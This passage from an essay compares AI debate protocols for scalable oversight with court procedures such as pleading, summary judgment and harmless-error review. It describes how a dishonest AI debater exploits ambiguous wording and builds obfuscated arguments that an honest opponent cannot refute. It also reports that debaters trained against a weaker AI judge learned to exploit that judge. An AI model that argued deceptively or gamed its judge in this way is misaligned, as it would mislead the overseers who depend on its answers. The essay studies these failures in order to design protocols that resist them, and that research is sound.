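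Lawyers choose their own points of error, but the OpenAI team had to decide who would choose the topic of the next round. At first the dishonest debater chose, to make the test of the rules harder. Barnes and Christiano later considered choosing at random between the two debaters' proposals, but a dishonest debater could then return to the same question whenever its proposal was picked, and the debate might never end. Under their final rules, a debater must give up a small part of its score to choose the topic, and the debate stops if neither is willing to.

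If a seller produces a genuine one-minute certificate and a genuine contract, the rule about misleading implications lets the honest debater accept both and make the next round about whether they show that the pumps met the rating. A buyer who raised a similar objection by demurrer would give up the right to contest the facts, while the debater gives up only the chance to use that round for something else.

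### Why ambiguity survived narrowing

Once the debates moved to one claim at a time, the dishonest debater began to exploit the wording of the claim. One of the team's puzzles concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. A dishonest debater could argue that when the air escapes, the iceberg displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but this does not make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but the displacement does not increase. The debater used whichever meaning protected the claim under attack.

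Narrowing makes this trick easier because it removes the context. A debate judge who looks only at the claim about displacement cannot see that the overflow argument needs a different meaning. The honest debater can explain the trick, but the team found that explanations did not work reliably within the few hundred characters allowed.

The rule about questioning a copy addresses this. The honest debater asks a copy of its opponent, saved when the opponent made the statement, whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy does not know which claim the honest debater will attack, so it cannot choose the convenient meaning. The honest debater then attacks the step to the overflow if the copy says "only the ice", or the claim about displacement if it says "ice and air". If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the debate judge the contradiction. The questioning happens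 outside the main exchange, so the judge spends no time on it unless a debater quotes an answer.

Trial lawyers get some of the same benefit by questioning witnesses under oath before trial and quoting the answers later. For example, the buyer's lawyer might ask the seller's sales director early on what "rated to 10 bar" means. But the director has probably already discussed the case with the seller's lawyer, while a saved copy contains no information from after it was saved.

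People cannot be copied, so the team tried to approximate the rule in its human debates. In one version, they called in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement. In another, the debaters went back to that point and replayed the debate from there. Both were substitutes for a test with AI debaters. The team also suspected that the rule might make training unstable, since it rewards a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent while still agreeing with its own copies.

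Barnes and Christiano also changed the scoring to handle uncertain claims. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debate judge simply rewards whoever was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Under Barnes and Christiano's rule, each debater's score is instead the logarithm of the probability that debater gave to the actual outcome. Compared with the honest debater, the dishonest one then gains about 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, an average loss of about 0.09 points. Civil juries don't score lawyers this way, so a lawyer who calls a claim certain when it is only 60% likely loses nothing unless the jurors notice.

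### Arguments too long to check

Obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the false step, defeated these rules. Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for making one. To defend a false answer, the dishonest debater picks a related statement that has about an even chance of being true, then claims that the statement is true and that it implies the answer. One of these claims must be false, but the opponent does not know which. The dishonest debater defends each claim in the same way, so the opponent has to guess at every step. After ten steps, the opponent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having picked the false claim every time. Otherwise the last claim is true and the dishonest debater wins.

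The debate judge cannot guard against obfuscated arguments by distrusting long ones, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. A dishonest opponent can claim that such an argument must contain a mistake somewhere, just as an honest opponent would claim about an obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a debate can establish only arguments that are short enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to remain correct unless they contain many flaws.

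A similar problem can arise in court. Suppose the seller of the pumps relies on a thousand-step computer simulation instead of a test. The buyer's engineers are sure the result is wrong but cannot say which step is wrong. Courts have several ways to deal with this.

The burden of proof is on the seller, so if the simulation leaves the jury undecided, the buyer wins without finding the mistake. Under the 2020 debate rules, a claim stands if the opponent cannot show a flaw, which in effect puts the burden on whoever objects. Putting the burden on the seller has a drawback too, since a seller with a correct simulation that nobody can follow will lose.

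Discovery would let the buyer ask for the simulation's files, including earlier runs that gave a different answer. A debater has no right to its opponent's working notes. Sharing them might not help much, because Barnes and Christiano point out that even an honest debater may have to give an argument that differs from its real reasons. For example, an expert may trust, from experience, a method that a layperson would need a hundred steps to check.

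Experts can also avoid the simulation. The buyer's engineer, or one appointed by a German judge, can put a pump on a test bench. If it bursts at 8 bar, the judge or jury can reject the simulation without knowing where it went wrong. The OpenAI team saw a similar case in a debate about water squirting from pipes. The honest side had a simple argument, based on the impossibility of perpetual motion, that its opponent's answer was wrong, but could not find the flaw in the opponent's reasoning. That argument might have been enough in court. The team did not want to rely on it because the debate judge would then have to weigh two large arguments against each other, which zooming is supposed to avoid.

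Litigation costs discourage some complexity. The seller has to pay the people who build the simulation, and if it loses in England, it will generally have to pay the buyer's lawyers too. Judges can also limit the number of claims, as in the *Katz* patent case. An AI debater, however, can write a thousand steps in seconds at almost no cost, and the fee for choosing a topic penalises delay but not complexity.

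A debate under the 2020 rules therefore lacks three of the protections a court would give the buyer: a burden of proof on the party making the claim, a right to see the other side's files, and an independent test of the conclusion. Researchers have since worked mainly on the burden of proof.

### Making the claimant find the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes what the two debaters do. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The debate judge rules at the end, and Alice's reward depends on how wrong Bob was.

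Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by 10 percentage points. If she splits that subclaim in the same way, he will be off by about one point. She earns very little because she cannot find a subclaim on which he is badly wrong. Alice is now at a disadvantage because she doesn't know which subclaim is false, whereas under the 2020 rules Bob's not knowing decided the debate.

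The rule resembles the one in *Celotex*, where the defendant needed only to point out that the plaintiff lacked evidence. But Bob takes a greater risk than Celotex did, because Alice can exploit any estimate she knows to be wrong. If he gives low probabilities to subclaims she can prove, she wins.

The rule also prevents some correct arguments from winning. If Alice's argument needs 20 independent steps and Bob gives each a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all 20 are true is only 36%, which is the conjunction problem again. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a stable argument, one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. Alice loses if she is honest but cannot find a stable argument. They accept this as the safer mistake, since the protocol provides no way to distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones.

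They expect legal arguments to be stable because they combine many uncertain pieces of evidence. This is plausible for the evidence about one element. If five engineers tested the pumps and one made a mistake, the other four still support the seller. It is less true of the whole claim, because the seller loses if any one of its four elements fails.

Bob also needs a lot of computation because he has to consider every combination of true and false subclaims. The bound on his computation includes a factor that is about 4,000 for four subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so the protocol suits arguments that split into a few parts at a time. The paper's first version, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. The July 2026 version corrects it.

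### Losing because the argument is fragile

The October 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues still requires a stable argument but gives Bob a simpler job, since he never needs to know which of Alice's subclaims are false. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob can object that her breakdown is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

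Their example is a statistical method that rests on support from a majority of the relevant papers. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice claims that 66 support the method. If most papers don't support it, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob has slightly more than a 1 in 4 chance of catching her by checking one of the 66 at random. Ten random checks would catch her about 95% of the time.

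Now suppose Alice claims the support of only 50 of the 99 papers, so that one false paper would overturn her majority. Randomly checking ten of the 50 would miss a single false paper 80% of the time. Under the protocol, Bob checks no papers and instead shows that the majority depends on a single one, so Alice loses even if all 50 are sound.

Li and colleagues measure this fragility with fractional block sensitivity, which equals one divided by the chance that Bob catches a lie when he chooses what to check in the best possible way.

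| Alice's argument | Fewest errors that could overturn it | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the method | 17 | about 4 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the method | 1 | 50 |
| All four elements of the pump claim hold | 1 | 4 |
| All 20 steps of a chain hold | 1 | 20 |

The seller's claim has so few parts that it is no more sensitive than the strong majority. If the rules set the limit at 5, the seller and the first Alice could continue, while the other two would lose.

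Debate reduces the amount of checking even more when it has several levels. If every subclaim about a paper rests on 99 more statements, and each of those on another 99, checking everything means reading almost a million statements. With a sensitivity of 4 at each of the three levels, one debate catches a false claim at least 1 time in 64. About 190 debates would catch it 95% of the time, and the debate judge would decide one small question in each. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers.

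Courts, unlike the debate protocol, have no rule against winning narrowly. A five to four decision of the Supreme Court is as binding as a unanimous one, and a plaintiff who barely meets the burden of proof recovers as much as one with overwhelming evidence. The closest legal counterpart to the protocol's rule is the harmless-error rule, since both depend on whether a mistake would change the result. An appeal court considers this question after it has found an error and reads the transcript to answer it, while Bob considers it before anyone has found an error and needs to see only how the parts of the argument combine.

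The protocol has no harmless-error rule once the debate reaches the debate judge. Suppose the method is sound and Alice has cited 66 papers honestly, but is mistaken about one. An appeal court would ignore the mistake because it does not affect the majority. In the debate, Alice loses if Bob happens to choose that paper, so the guarantee that an honest Alice always wins holds only if she makes no mistakes. She would lose only 1 debate in 66 this way, while a liar would lose at least 1 in 4, so training still rewards honesty. But anyone who uses ten checks to decide whether a particular answer is right would reject the honest Alice about 14% of the time.

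Both protocols are mathematical results, and they treat the debate judge's answer to the final question as correct.

### What the experiments have tested

The OpenAI team wanted debate judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Later experiments have mostly compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong.

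The early results depended on whether the debaters had information that the debate judge lacked. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), short debates in 2022 did not help people answer questions about passages, but debate beat consultancy in 2023 when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that experiments in 2024 found smaller gains in mathematics, coding and logic. A hidden passage makes debating easier because one accurate quotation can settle a dispute, as a damaging email can if the pump buyer finds one.

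In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 assessed factual claims about it more accurately after a debate than after consultancy. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better, and they were less likely to abandon a correct belief. The benefit was greatest for people with mainstream views, though debate also reduced overconfidence among sceptics.

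AI judges seem to benefit less from debate than human judges do, according to the October 2026 study *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. This matters because researchers expect to use AI judges for most training debates, as people's time is too expensive. The study cites 2026 work in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. It also tests panels of judges. Courts have long used juries and panels, and Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote among judges in 2018.

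None of these experiments isolates the effect of narrowing. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, comparing ordinary debate with a cooperative procedure on expert-level questions. In the cooperative procedure, two models start with different answers. Each turn, they identify the crux, the premise or step that explains why they disagree, and each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or run out of turns, and a weaker model then gives the final answer. The weaker model was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after ordinary debate, which is about what it would get by choosing between the two answers at random.

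The cooperative procedure resembles the meeting of experts under Part 35 more than it resembles pleading. It changes two things at once, since the models focus on one disputed point and can also concede, which the ordinary debaters could not. When the models agree, the judge nearly always accepts their answer, so much of the gain may come from strong models correcting each other. If both settle on the wrong answer, the judge has little protection. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models generally try to argue honestly, and say their procedure is as vulnerable as debate if one does not. The 2020 rules were for debates in which one side lies, so the result does not show how well those rules work.

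Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of adversarial zooming and free-form debate using the same questions, debaters and judges. The Ontario researchers randomly assigned similar cases to have a conference or not. A debate experiment could make this kind of comparison much more easily, because the same question can go through both procedures.

Evidence about the debate judge's time is mostly theoretical. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and others, 2026) counts the bits (single yes-or-no values) the judge must read. One debater writes out every step of a computation, and the other points to a step they say is wrong. The judge reads the step's location, its claimed result and its two inputs. For a computation with about a million steps, this takes at most 23 bits, 20 of them for the location. The calculation assumes debaters with unlimited ability, so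 it leaves out the obfuscated argument problem. The bit count is also a poor guide to how long a person would need to understand a disputed sentence about icebergs.

### Which conditions each device secures

The table shows how far each court device and debate protocol meets the three conditions for letting a verdict on one point settle the whole dispute. The entries for the two newest protocols describe what their designers have proved, since neither has a practical record like that of the court devices.

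| Device | Are the undisputed points true? | Does the whole follow from the parts? | Is the narrow decision right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-law pleading | Often unknown, since a party could give only one answer | Mostly, because judges could test it on a demurrer | Not secured |
| Stipulations and admissions | Not secured, since a party may concede to save money | Partly, because courts can reject agreements about the law | Not secured, and the jury may lose context |
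| Summary judgment | Partly, because parties must cite evidence | Yes, if the judge reads the law correctly | Partly, since only one answer should be reasonable |
| Split trial | Not affected | Partly, since votes on issues can contradict votes on the result | Partly, because the jury hears less prejudicial evidence but also less of the story |
| Lists and schedules in arbitration | Not secured | Partly, since separate rows can hide connections | Not secured |
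| Appeal on points of error | Not secured, because most unraised errors stand | Yes, through the harmless-error rule | Partly, through more than one judge and a written record |
| Debate rules of 2020 | Only if an honest debater can find the flaw | Yes, if a debater disputes a misleading implication | Not secured |
| Prover-estimator debate | On average, because Bob can doubt claims he cannot refute | Yes, under a rule agreed in advance | Assumed |
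| Sensitivity protocol of Li and colleagues | Very likely, after enough random checks | Yes, and fragile arguments lose | Assumed |
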